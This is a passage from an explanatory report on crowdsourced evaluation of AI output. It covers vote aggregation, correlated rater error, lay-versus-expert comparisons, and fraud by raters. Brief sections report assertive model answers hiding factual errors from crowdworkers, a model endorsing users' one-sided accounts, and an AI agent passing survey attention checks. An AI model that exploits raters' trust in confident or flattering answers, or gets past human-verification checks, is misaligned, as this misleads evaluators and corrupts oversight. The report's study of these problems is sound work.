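Which items get the extra labels also matters. Sheng and colleagues found that choosing the items with the most mixed votes wastes labels, because a mixed vote can still give a reliable answer. If raters are right 60% of the time, the majority answer is almost certainly correct for an item with 600 votes for and 400 against. With three votes for and none against, there is still a 23% chance that all three raters are wrong. The best rule they tested chose items where the vote counts left the answer in doubt and the classifier was also unsure. It gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every item got the same number of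 labels.

Sheng and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the errors in their study were independent. They expected real raters to make correlated errors, and some items to be harder than others.

### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

Simple majority voting also gives every rater equal weight. Sheng and colleagues worked out when this makes a group of three less accurate than its best rater. For example, if the raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time.

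A better solution is to give the more accurate raters more weight. If a rater is right with probability p, then by Bayes' rule each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen label by p / (1 − p). Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla 60%. Ann's vote multiplies the odds by 9, and Ben's and Carla's by 1.5 each. If Ann labels an answer acceptable and Ben and Carla label it unacceptable, the odds that Ann is right are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1 (assuming both labels are equally common). A majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, and the weighted vote 90%.

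Snow and colleagues similarly estimated each worker's error rates from items that experts had labelled. Using these rates to weight workers' labels raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the event-ordering task.

An evaluator with no expert labels can still estimate the weights. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a method that uses the pattern of agreement between raters. It was developed for patient records, where several doctors may write down different answers and nobody knows the true one. Ann and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of answers. Ann and Carla also agree on 58%, while Ben and Carla agree on only 52%. If their errors are independent and all three do better than chance, these figures are possible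 only if Ann is 90% accurate and Ben and Carla are each 60% accurate.

The method finds such values by repeated correction:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates and Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each answer is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the estimates stop changing.

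With many answers from Ann, Ben and Carla, the first round gives estimated accuracies of 82% for Ann and 76% for each of the others. These estimates are too close together because Ben and Carla help form the majority they are checked against. By the sixth round, the estimates are 77% and 64%, and Ann's vote counts for more than the other two combined. The estimates then move slowly towards 90% and 60%; Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure".

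The full method estimates a table for each rater instead of a single accuracy, because people can be better at recognising one category than another. It also estimates how common each category is. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 80% of items belong to category 2. Two raters choose category 1, but they mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items in just that way. The third rater, who is more reliable, chooses category 2. Multiplying the probabilities gives

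- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 2 therefore has an 89% chance of being right, although the majority voted for category 1. A rater whose mix of answers is the same for every item has no influence on the result. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided that most of the others are honest. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowd labels for the meanings of 45 words. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as labels from trained annotators.

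A category's frequency matters most when evaluators are looking for something rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether images contained a given thing, such as a lizard, and found that about 13% of their labels were wrong. Combining the labels by Bayes' rule, with a starting assumption that 1% of images contained the thing, gave the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings. At those rates, if two of three workers say that an image contains a lizard, the chance that it does is only about 6%. By the same arithmetic, if a chatbot gave a dangerous dose in one answer out of 100, most of the answers that a two-to-one vote flagged would be safe.

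*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) extends the method to allow for differences between items. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) apply it to pairwise comparisons of model output, with an error table for each human rater and a separate allowance for ties. On a set of summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers, their program distinguished the two groups without information on who belonged to which. They also prove that raters must be free to declare a tie. If raters have to choose, an even split could mean that the outputs are equally good or that raters strongly disagree, and no later analysis can separate the two.

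### More items or more raters per item

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 labels might collect one on each of 1,000 items or ten on each of 100. As with GDPval, spreading them out usually gives a more precise average score. With B labels in total and k on each item, the formula for the margin becomes

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 × (1 + (k − 1) × kappa) / B)

With 1,000 labels and a kappa of 0.2, the margin is 3.1 points for one label per item, 4.2 points for five and 5.2 points for ten. This assumes that new items are free. If they aren't, the best number of labels per item is

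k = √((cost of an item / cost of a label) × (1 − kappa) / kappa)

If an item costs 20 times as much as a label and kappa is 0.2, the best number of labels per item is about nine. For GDPval, where a task took seven hours to prepare and about one hour to judge, the formula gives three verdicts per task when evaluating a single model. If seven models share the preparation time, it gives one verdict per task for each model.

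Averaging single votes understates the differences between models, because raters' random errors pull every win rate towards 50%. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 80% of items, and raters are right 60% of the time. They will pick A on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of items, and more single votes will only make that 56% more precise. The models stay in the same order, but the smaller differences take more labels to detect. An evaluator who knows how accurate the raters are can work back from 56% to 80%. Otherwise, the remedy is to collect several labels per item and use the majority vote.

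More raters per item also help when the goal is to measure the range of human opinion on each item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this by simulation in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They used data sets of offensive tweets and toxic comments that had five ratings per item, and generated artificial ratings with a similar statistical pattern. One artificial model reproduced the human pattern and another distorted it slightly. They then counted how many ratings it took to show reliably that the first model was better.

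For a fixed total number of responses, collecting up to 100 per item could give more reliable results than collecting fewer on more items, and five to ten per item were often too few. Homan and colleagues compared models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and people's average rating. Even with 1,000 items, this comparison needed at least 25 raters per item, because it depends on an accurate human average. If ratings of a comment typically differ from their mean by one point on a five-point scale, the average of five ratings is typically off by 0.45 points, and the average of 100 by 0.1. An error of 0.45 points would hide a small difference between two models. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters, because a small error in the average rarely changes which model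 is closer.

The simulation treated every response as if it came from a different person. In practice one person rates many items, and a strict rater is strict about all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real data that tracked each rater across items. In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Telling two artificial models apart by accuracy took 500 labels when the resampling ignored these batches and 2,500 when it kept them together. For mean absolute error and some other measures, the number rose from 500 to 1,000.

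The fivefold increase is approximate. Pandita and colleagues tested only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 labels, so the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold. The weaker model had 30% of its responses changed at random, and a smaller difference between models would take more labels to detect.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the loss. If a rater's personal habits account for a share r of the variation in labels, m labels from that rater are worth m / (1 + (m − 1) × r) labels that each come from a different person. With r at 10%, 20 labels from one person are worth about seven. Differences between the physicians who graded HealthBench explained only 2.4% of the variance, so 20 labels from one of them would be worth about 14. Personal habits are still random error because they differ from rater to rater, but only adding raters can average them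 out. Evaluators with a fixed number of labels to collect should therefore spread them across more raters.

Pandita and colleagues' results don't support a single rule for the number of raters per item. For accuracy, the best number was one in the toxicity data and 40 in a set of 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety. An evaluator can collect many ratings on a small pilot sample and use them to decide how to spend the rest of the budget.

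### Two recent crowds

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, tested crowdsourcing on answers written from search results, which many chatbots now produce. For each of 65 topics, they collected three answers written by people and three by GPT-4o. Five workers from a pool of 420 compared each pair of answers, judging which was better overall and on six specific qualities, such as breadth and ease of reading. The 47,320 labels cost about 6 cents each, so a combined verdict from five people cost about 30 cents. The price per label was about 50 times what Snow and colleagues had paid, though the texts were much longer.

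The five workers were paid $13.20 an hour each, so having all five do a task that takes one person an hour would cost $66. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost about 50% more for the same task, and an expert paid $60 would cost slightly less.

At first the workers hardly agreed, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. The researchers then estimated each worker's competence with a method related to Dawid and Skene's and removed roughly the weakest quarter, which raised agreement to 0.41. Excluding the fifth of pairs on which most questions had no majority answer raised it to 0.48. Some of the rise is automatic, because the method rates people as less competent when they disagree with the rest. But comparing answers in pairs clearly helped. When workers rated answers one at a time, agreement was only 0.21 even after the same correction.

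Gienapp and colleagues concluded that the combined labels were reliable, but they have less evidence that the labels were correct. Three of the researchers acted as experts on 30 pairs, chosen because the crowd had found them hard, and they barely agreed with one another either. The study also left out factual correctness, which would have required workers to check each answer against its sources. It therefore supports using a crowd to judge clarity and thoroughness, but not factual correctness.

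*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison with an expert, although its raters judged TikTok comments written by people, not model output. The comments came from the accounts of German political parties, and raters had to decide whether each was hostile to immigrants. In an early version of the form, this was a single question, and agreement was poor (kappa of 0.175). The researchers then replaced it with two questions: whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. They also kept only the six of eight recruits who passed a test. With both changes, agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha.

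An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). On comments where the crowd had been unanimous, agreement was 96.3%. The expert also agreed with individual raters more than the raters agreed with one another (average kappa 0.65 versus 0.47). Random error would produce this pattern, just as Ann agrees with Ben and Carla more often than they agree with each other.

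With only 120 comments, the 88.3% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. There was also only one expert, so we can't tell whether a second would have agreed with the first more often than the crowd did. Still, this is good evidence for the substitution argument on tasks that native speakers can understand without training, once the questions on the form are clear.

The crowd's labels were also cheap, at about 8 cents per comment, but labels from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. Hakimi and colleagues used both kinds to train programs that detect hostile comments. Programs trained on 24,774 of the model's labels did better than programs trained on 3,800 of the crowd's, and the model's labels cost about a tenth as much in total. Hakimi and colleagues still tested both against the crowd's majority verdicts.

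## Shared error: mistakes that more non-experts do not remove

The people who labelled TikTok comments for Hakimi and colleagues could understand what they were judging, so most of their errors were probably individual mistakes. When raters don't understand the material, the same answer can mislead most of them. Their errors are then not independent, so the substitution argument fails at its third premise.

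### What a crowd is worth when errors are correlated

Suppose n raters score the same answer, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their scores is then only as precise as the average of this many independent raters:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error. The average of n independent errors has a variance of σ²/n. If the raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, each pair of raters adds a term, which raises the variance to σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n. The effective number of raters is σ² divided by this variance. The same formula discounts repeated labels from a single strict rater, but here the labels come from different people judging one answer.

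If the correlation between raters' errors, ρ, is 0.2, a hundred raters give the same precision as 100 / 20.8 = 4.8 independent ones. At $15 an hour, the hundred raters cost $1,500 for an hour's work, while five independent raters would give slightly more precision for $75. The effective number of raters can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here, however many people the evaluator hires.

| Raters | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
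|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Majority votes have a similar limit. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time can match an expert who is right 82% of the time if the raters' errors are independent. Now suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on four answers in five, but every fifth answer contains a plausible mistake that only 30% of raters notice. Each rater still averages 70%, but the correlation between raters' errors is about 0.19. Five raters then reach 79% and 13 reach 81%, and no crowd of any size matches the expert. Accuracy falls back towards 80% in larger crowds because they get nearly every ordinary answer right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

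Weighting the raters can make matters worse. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each rater's accuracy from patterns of agreement and assumes that errors are independent. Suppose again that Ann is right 90% of the time and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time, but that Ben and Carla now make the same mistakes and agree on every answer. Ann still agrees with each of them on 58% of answers. If errors were independent and every rater did better than chance, these agreement rates would be possible only if Ben and Carla were always right and Ann were right 58% of the time. The method would therefore ignore Ann, the best rater. An evaluator needs some answers with correct labels from another source to detect this problem.

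### A shift in one direction

Correlation does not capture a mistake that raters make on every answer. If they all score everything half a point too high, and otherwise err at random, ρ is zero and the average is still half a point too high. For a single answer,

expected squared error = shift² + σ² / effective number of raters

Adding raters shrinks only the second term. Adding answers doesn't reduce the shift either, but it does help with plausible mistakes in individual answers, which tend to cancel out if they favour each model equally often.

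A shift in scores that is the same for every model does not change the ranking, but a shift that is larger for some models can. Suppose doctors would give model A 3.4 and model B 3.6, but laypeople add half a point to A because its answers sound confident. Laypeople will then rank A first, at 3.9 to 3.6. Increasing the number of lay raters from ten to 10,000 would remove the evaluator's doubt about this ranking but would not correct it.

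Measures of agreement differ in how they treat a constant shift between two groups' scores. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowdworkers' median scores with experts' scores for the same summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.35 for consistency with the source article and −0.39 for fluency. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied. A negative alpha therefore need not mean that the crowd ranked the summaries in reverse order. If experts gave nearly every summary a 5 and the crowd gave nearly every one a 4, alpha would be close to −1 even without any disagreement about which summaries were better. A correlation coefficient ignores a constant shift, so calculating both measures is useful.

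### Judging by what can be seen

Raters who cannot check an answer must still rate it, so they rely on visible features such as fluency, length, formatting and confidence. Because every rater sees the same text, these features push many of their ratings in the same direction. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Mechanical Turk workers tended to judge generated text by its form instead of its content. They also cite a 2020 study that found crowdworkers suitable for judging some qualities of text but recommended experts for judging usefulness and repetition.

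The cue can be hard to identify afterwards. In the medical experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants found the chatbot's low-accuracy answers as easy to understand as its accurate ones (4.56 and 4.53 out of 5), and both easier than the doctors' (4.32). Yet the three sets of answers did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score. Participants also guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so giving more weight to confident raters would not have helped.

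Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested one cue, assertiveness, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. They also checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
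|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 50 or 60 outputs, so the difference they found between cautious and assertive answers could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance. But the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so an independent panel would have been better.

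Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Hosking and colleagues also asked whether an answer misrepresented anything in the request, such as a news article to be summarised. Anyone could check this by reading both texts, but crowd workers found such errors in 2.6% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. For factual errors, workers were instructed to use Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, which is little time to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

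Workers' overall impressions also affected their specific judgements, even though the form asked about accuracy separately. Some pairs included an answer to a different request as an attention check. Workers rightly marked this answer as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the mismatch did not make its facts any less accurate.

### Translators, teachers and scientists

The best-known comparisons of experts and crowds predate 2025 and use models that are now obsolete, but they still show which mistakes crowds share.

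Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-examined a 2020 contest in machine translation. For each of two language pairs, they took ten translations of the same news texts, some by people and the rest by machines. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored them on the same scale from 0 to 6, so a difference in forms can't explain the results. These are some of the scores from English to German:

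| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation, freely reworded | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

Measured against the professionals' scores, the crowd overrated the best human translation by 0.15 points and the best machine translation by 1.16. This uneven error changed the ranking. The crowd preferred two machine translations to the reworded human translation, while the professionals preferred the reworded one to every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine first and one of the two human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations at the top.

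Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers favour literal translations because such translations are easy to rate. When a second group of professionals marked every error, most of the serious errors were mistranslated words and phrases. A sentence with a mistranslated phrase can still read well, so only a reader who compares it closely with the original will notice the mistake.

Crowd workers were probably better at evaluating machine translation when the translations were worse. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that the studies supporting crowdsourced evaluation used older systems, and that their findings may not carry over to better ones. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that Mechanical Turk workers ranked ten systems in much the same order whether they heard the translations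 or read them. This is evidence that a crowd's ranking is repeatable, but not that professionals would agree with it, because an error the workers share would also be repeated.

Some of what looks like shared error comes from the design of the task. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared how Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers scored 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2 on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-2's stories were as grammatical as the human ones but strayed from their prompts. The teachers noticed this, rating GPT-2's stories 2.54 for relevance and the human stories 3.82. The workers rated GPT-2's stories 3.44, and three groups of workers rated the human stories between 3.46 and 3.71.

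Each group of workers had seen only one kind of story, whereas the same teachers rated both. When Karpinska and colleagues showed new workers a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, the relevance scores moved apart, to 3.49 for human stories and 2.70 for GPT-2 stories. Workers could already see the fault but had no common standard for scoring it. A pairwise comparison or a reference text can therefore remove a shift caused by how people use a scale, but it does not help a rater who lacks the necessary knowledge.

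Experts were also affordable in this case. Having each of 200 stories rated three times cost $144 with the workers, $187.50 with the teachers and $262.50 with three other teachers hired through a freelance site.

Science questions are much harder. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions so that people could not find the answers by searching. According to the description in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a PhD in the right field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, with unrestricted web access and over 30 minutes spent per question on average. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

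We can't tell from the 34% alone whether a vote among those non-experts would have done better. Each person would average 34% if they knew the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. If different people knew different answers, a large enough vote would find most of them. If everybody knew the same 12%, a vote of a thousand people would still score about 34%. If a tempting wrong option attracted most of the guesses, the vote would do worse than one person.

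GPQA's questions are also harder for non-experts than most requests to a chatbot. The gap is widest in the popular "Diamond" subset because it keeps only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. GPQA's participants answered the questions themselves, whereas a rater usually sees a model's answer and its reasoning. The reasoning may help a non-expert find a mistake, or it may make the mistake more convincing.

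### Newer models, same gap?

Recent studies of medical answers mostly find that laypeople are more easily satisfied than doctors. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten laypeople judged every answer trustworthy, while experts' average accuracy scores ranged from 3.7 to 4.3 across three scenarios. The lowest score is not alarming, but one could not tell from the laypeople's ratings which scenario had the least accurate answers.

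Experts and non-experts sometimes disagree about which answer is better. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of inflammatory bowel disease, physicians judged the doctors' answers more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients judged ChatGPT's more accurate. Both differences were small but statistically significant. Both groups also found ChatGPT's answers more complete, and patients may have taken completeness as a sign of accuracy.

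Laypeople's preferences can even conflict with what doctors value. Afolabi and colleagues compared three chatbots and found that laypeople had more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians scored higher for accuracy and completeness. For Gemini, however, laypeople placed more trust in the more accurate answers, so lay reactions that help identify accurate answers from one model may mislead with another. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes accompanied less agreement with the scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

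Raters can agree on which answer is better but disagree about which answers contain errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the three evaluators nearly always preferred the doctor's answer. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.94 on that choice but only 0.49 on which answers contained false information.

In law, *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that laypeople who did not know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. They may have taken complex language as a sign of quality. But their willingness to act doesn't show whether the advice was wrong, so this is weaker evidence of error than the medical studies provide.

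*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent comparison, concerns emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and two clinically trained raters and 94 laypeople (about three per reply) marked the replies. The study focused on "endorsement", meaning that the reply accepts the writer's account of what happened and who is to blame. Where both trained raters found a form of endorsement, the lay majority found it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). The lay majority did better at noticing comfort (86%).

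Chi and colleagues' figures suggest that much of what they call a blind spot is random error. If laypeople shared a blind spot, they would agree with each other and disagree with the experts. But they hardly agreed with each other on endorsement (a reliability of 0.08, where 1 is perfect), and the trained raters' agreement was only 0.40. If each layperson independently noticed an endorsement 57% of the time, a majority vote of three would find 60% of endorsements, and a majority vote of 41 would find about 80%. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

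*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes a similar pattern in some of its example conversations, where crowdworkers disagreed about whether a reply was dismissive or understanding but the experts never did.

Adding more raters would not change another of Chi and colleagues' results. When told to act as a friend, the model endorsed more and offered fewer alternative views than when told to act as a therapist. Laypeople rated the two styles about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They may be right that both feel helpful, but it would be a mistake to take their ratings as evidence that the replies contain equally little endorsement.

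### Where laypeople match specialists, and where specialists err together

Crowds do well when the task gives them all the information they need. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) tested this on four codecs, which compress speech for transmission. Two of them were generative models. In a MUSHRA test, listeners score several versions of a recording, including a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately degraded one. The listeners are usually specialists working in controlled conditions. Lechler and colleagues simplified the test for online listeners by using clips of about six seconds, and added a hearing test, a practice round and automatic checks that listeners could tell the original from the degraded copy.

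Listeners on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk ranked the four codecs in the same order as Cisco's in-house experts. Average scores for individual recordings correlated with the experts' at 0.95 on Prolific and 0.89 to 0.90 on Mechanical Turk. This level of agreement took about 15 responses per recording on Prolific and 25 on Mechanical Turk, compared with four to six from the experts.

When Lechler and colleagues repeated the tests months later, the two sets of scores from Mechanical Turk listeners had a correlation of 0.99. Random error had almost disappeared, but the scores still differed from the experts', partly because these listeners shared a tendency to rate good codecs too close to the top of the scale. Adding more of the same listeners would have reproduced that pattern. This error did no harm when choosing between four codecs, but it might have made two very good codecs impossible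 to tell apart.

Laypeople can also share the error of judging too harshly. In the study by Bai and colleagues, cancer patients distrusted a chatbot's replies on treatment decisions but trusted its replies on general education about as much as doctors' replies. They were clearly paying attention to what was at stake. But oncologists had found few errors in the treatment replies, so the patients' distrust was not a sign that they had detected any.

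Experts also share errors, and the effective-rater formula applies to them too. Five doctors whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. Such a correlation is plausible among people who learned from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, but it is hard to measure because the "correct" answers usually come from an expert panel. The physicians who gave lower ratings to answers they knew were machine-generated may have shared a prejudice.

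Expert judgement also contains plenty of ordinary noise. Two of Karpinska and colleagues' teachers re-rated the stories they had disagreed on most, and in about 20% of cases one of them changed their own earlier score. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. Discussion is a good way to correct lapses, but it can spread one person's mistake to the other, so evaluators should record independent labels before discussing them.

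### Could a careful outsider detect the error?

The evidence suggests asking, before hiring a crowd, whether a careful outsider could detect the error in the time allowed. The question specifies a careful outsider to exclude people who don't try, and it includes the time limit because Hosking and colleagues' workers missed errors that they could have found by reading more closely.

| Error | What an outsider needs | Could a careful outsider detect it? |
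|---|---|---|
| Distorted speech | The original recording | Yes, in seconds |
| A story that ignores its prompt | The prompt, and another story for comparison | Yes |
| A summary that misstates its source | The source, and time to read it | Yes, if the pay covers the reading |
| A reply that endorses a one-sided account | A clear definition and examples | Sometimes |
| A mistranslated phrase | A good command of both languages | Rarely |
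| A wrong answer to a GPQA question | Years of study | Rarely, even with half an hour and a search engine |

An evaluator who is unsure whether adding non-experts would reduce mistakes can run a small trial. Experts first find 50 outputs with errors and 50 without, and 20 non-experts then judge all of them under the planned conditions. The evaluator should count how many non-experts caught each error, because an average detection rate of 70% could mean that everyone misses the same 30% of errors.

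A majority vote will catch an error if most non-experts notice it and don't flag sound answers. If only five of 20 notice it, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to miss it. The evaluator can then try giving raters more time, the source text or a second answer for comparison, and send the errors most still miss to a specialist.

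## Careless raters, false identities and answers written by AI

The substitution argument's second premise is that each non-expert is right more often than wrong. This is often true of careful non-experts, but an evaluator who hires strangers online can't see whether they read the outputs, lied about who they are, or had a chatbot do the work.

### What each failure does to a score

Suppose that raters who do the job properly prefer model A to model B in 70% of comparisons, but 20% of the labels come from people who click at random. Random clickers pick A half the time, so the measured win rate is

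0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

Model A still wins, but its lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 16, and detecting the smaller lead takes about 56% more comparisons. An evaluator who knows the share of random labels can recover Model A's original win rate by calculating (66% − 10%) / 0.8 = 70%.

Other failures are harder to correct because they do not necessarily pull the score towards 50%. In the table, 80% of raters still prefer A 70% of the time, and the behaviour of the other 20% is invented for illustration.

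| Failure | What 20% of raters do | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Click at random | 66% |
| Misunderstanding | Pick the worse answer by mistake | 62% |
| False identity | Judge honestly, but belong to a group that prefers A only 40% of the time | 64% |
| Use of a language model | Submit the choice of a model that prefers A 90% of the time | 74% |

Inattentive raters may always choose the left-hand answer instead of clicking at random. If A is always on the left, this raises its win rate to 76%, so evaluators should shuffle the positions.

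Raters who use language models can also introduce shared error. Suppose 20 of 100 raters pass the task to the same model and submit identical answers. If the model errs as much as a person does, and the other 80 people err independently, the average of all 100 is only as precise as the average of 21 independent raters. Deleting the 20 would leave 80 independent raters, but weighting raters by estimated accuracy could give the 20 more influence, as it did for Ben and Carla when they agreed on every answer.

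### Inattention, misunderstanding and false identity

Some workers with good records on a platform still don't pay attention. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, recruited 200 US workers on Mechanical Turk to judge summaries. All had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Yet 62 failed an attention check that told them, in highlighted text, to ignore the question and select particular answers. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed workers with slightly weaker records and discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

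Misunderstanding can look like inattention in the data, but the remedy is better instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, asked crowd workers whether texts concerned an adversary's domestic politics. With the original instructions, agreement among the workers was close to chance (an alpha of 0.05). Other workers, randomly assigned to a version with clearer rules, reached 0.36 on the same 20 texts. Dismissing the first group as careless would have meant blaming them for unclear instructions. Huang and colleagues asked workers what would have helped with confusing questions, and 69% wanted to know the purpose of the question.

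Workers also give false answers about themselves. In the same survey, 52% said questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully, 42% said the same of gender and 32% of education. Their main motive was privacy. These figures don't measure how often people actually lie, but they are high enough to cast doubt on any breakdown of ratings by age or education. Other people lie to get paid. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker numbers. It also reports that some apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English.

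Companies that sell expert labels check identity more closely. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, follows a copywriter who joined Mercor. An AI interviewed her on camera, and she then had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. Such checks make it harder to fake a career, but they can't show that a real copywriter has good judgement.

### Answers written by AI

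*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) was the first well-known measurement of AI use in crowd work. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts, then ran a program trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, with a wide margin of error because the sample was only 46 summaries from 44 people.

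A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found that the rate of model use on Prolific was about one third. In a second experiment with 720 people, the rate was 28% without restrictions and 16% when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy. Of 31 workers whom the strictest checks identified, only 11 admitted using a model when asked.

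Those workers used AI to write one piece of text, but by 2025 an AI agent could complete an entire survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, so passing an attention check no longer shows that the respondent is a person. The experiment did not measure how many agents were taking surveys for money. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that an agent on a managed platform would also need a credible account history and would have to escape checks on its device and behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but they are right to distinguish between passing a survey's attention checks and passing a platform's checks.

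*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement. It used five tests that nearly all verified people passed and that commercial AI agents with simple instructions failed. Across seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among 211 people who took the survey in person. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Mechanical Turk, the source of much of the early evidence for crowdsourcing, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

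A study that Prolific funded found even fewer AI answers. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were worse than those a chatbot would give, so many probably came from older, scripted bots. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine the tool. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst.

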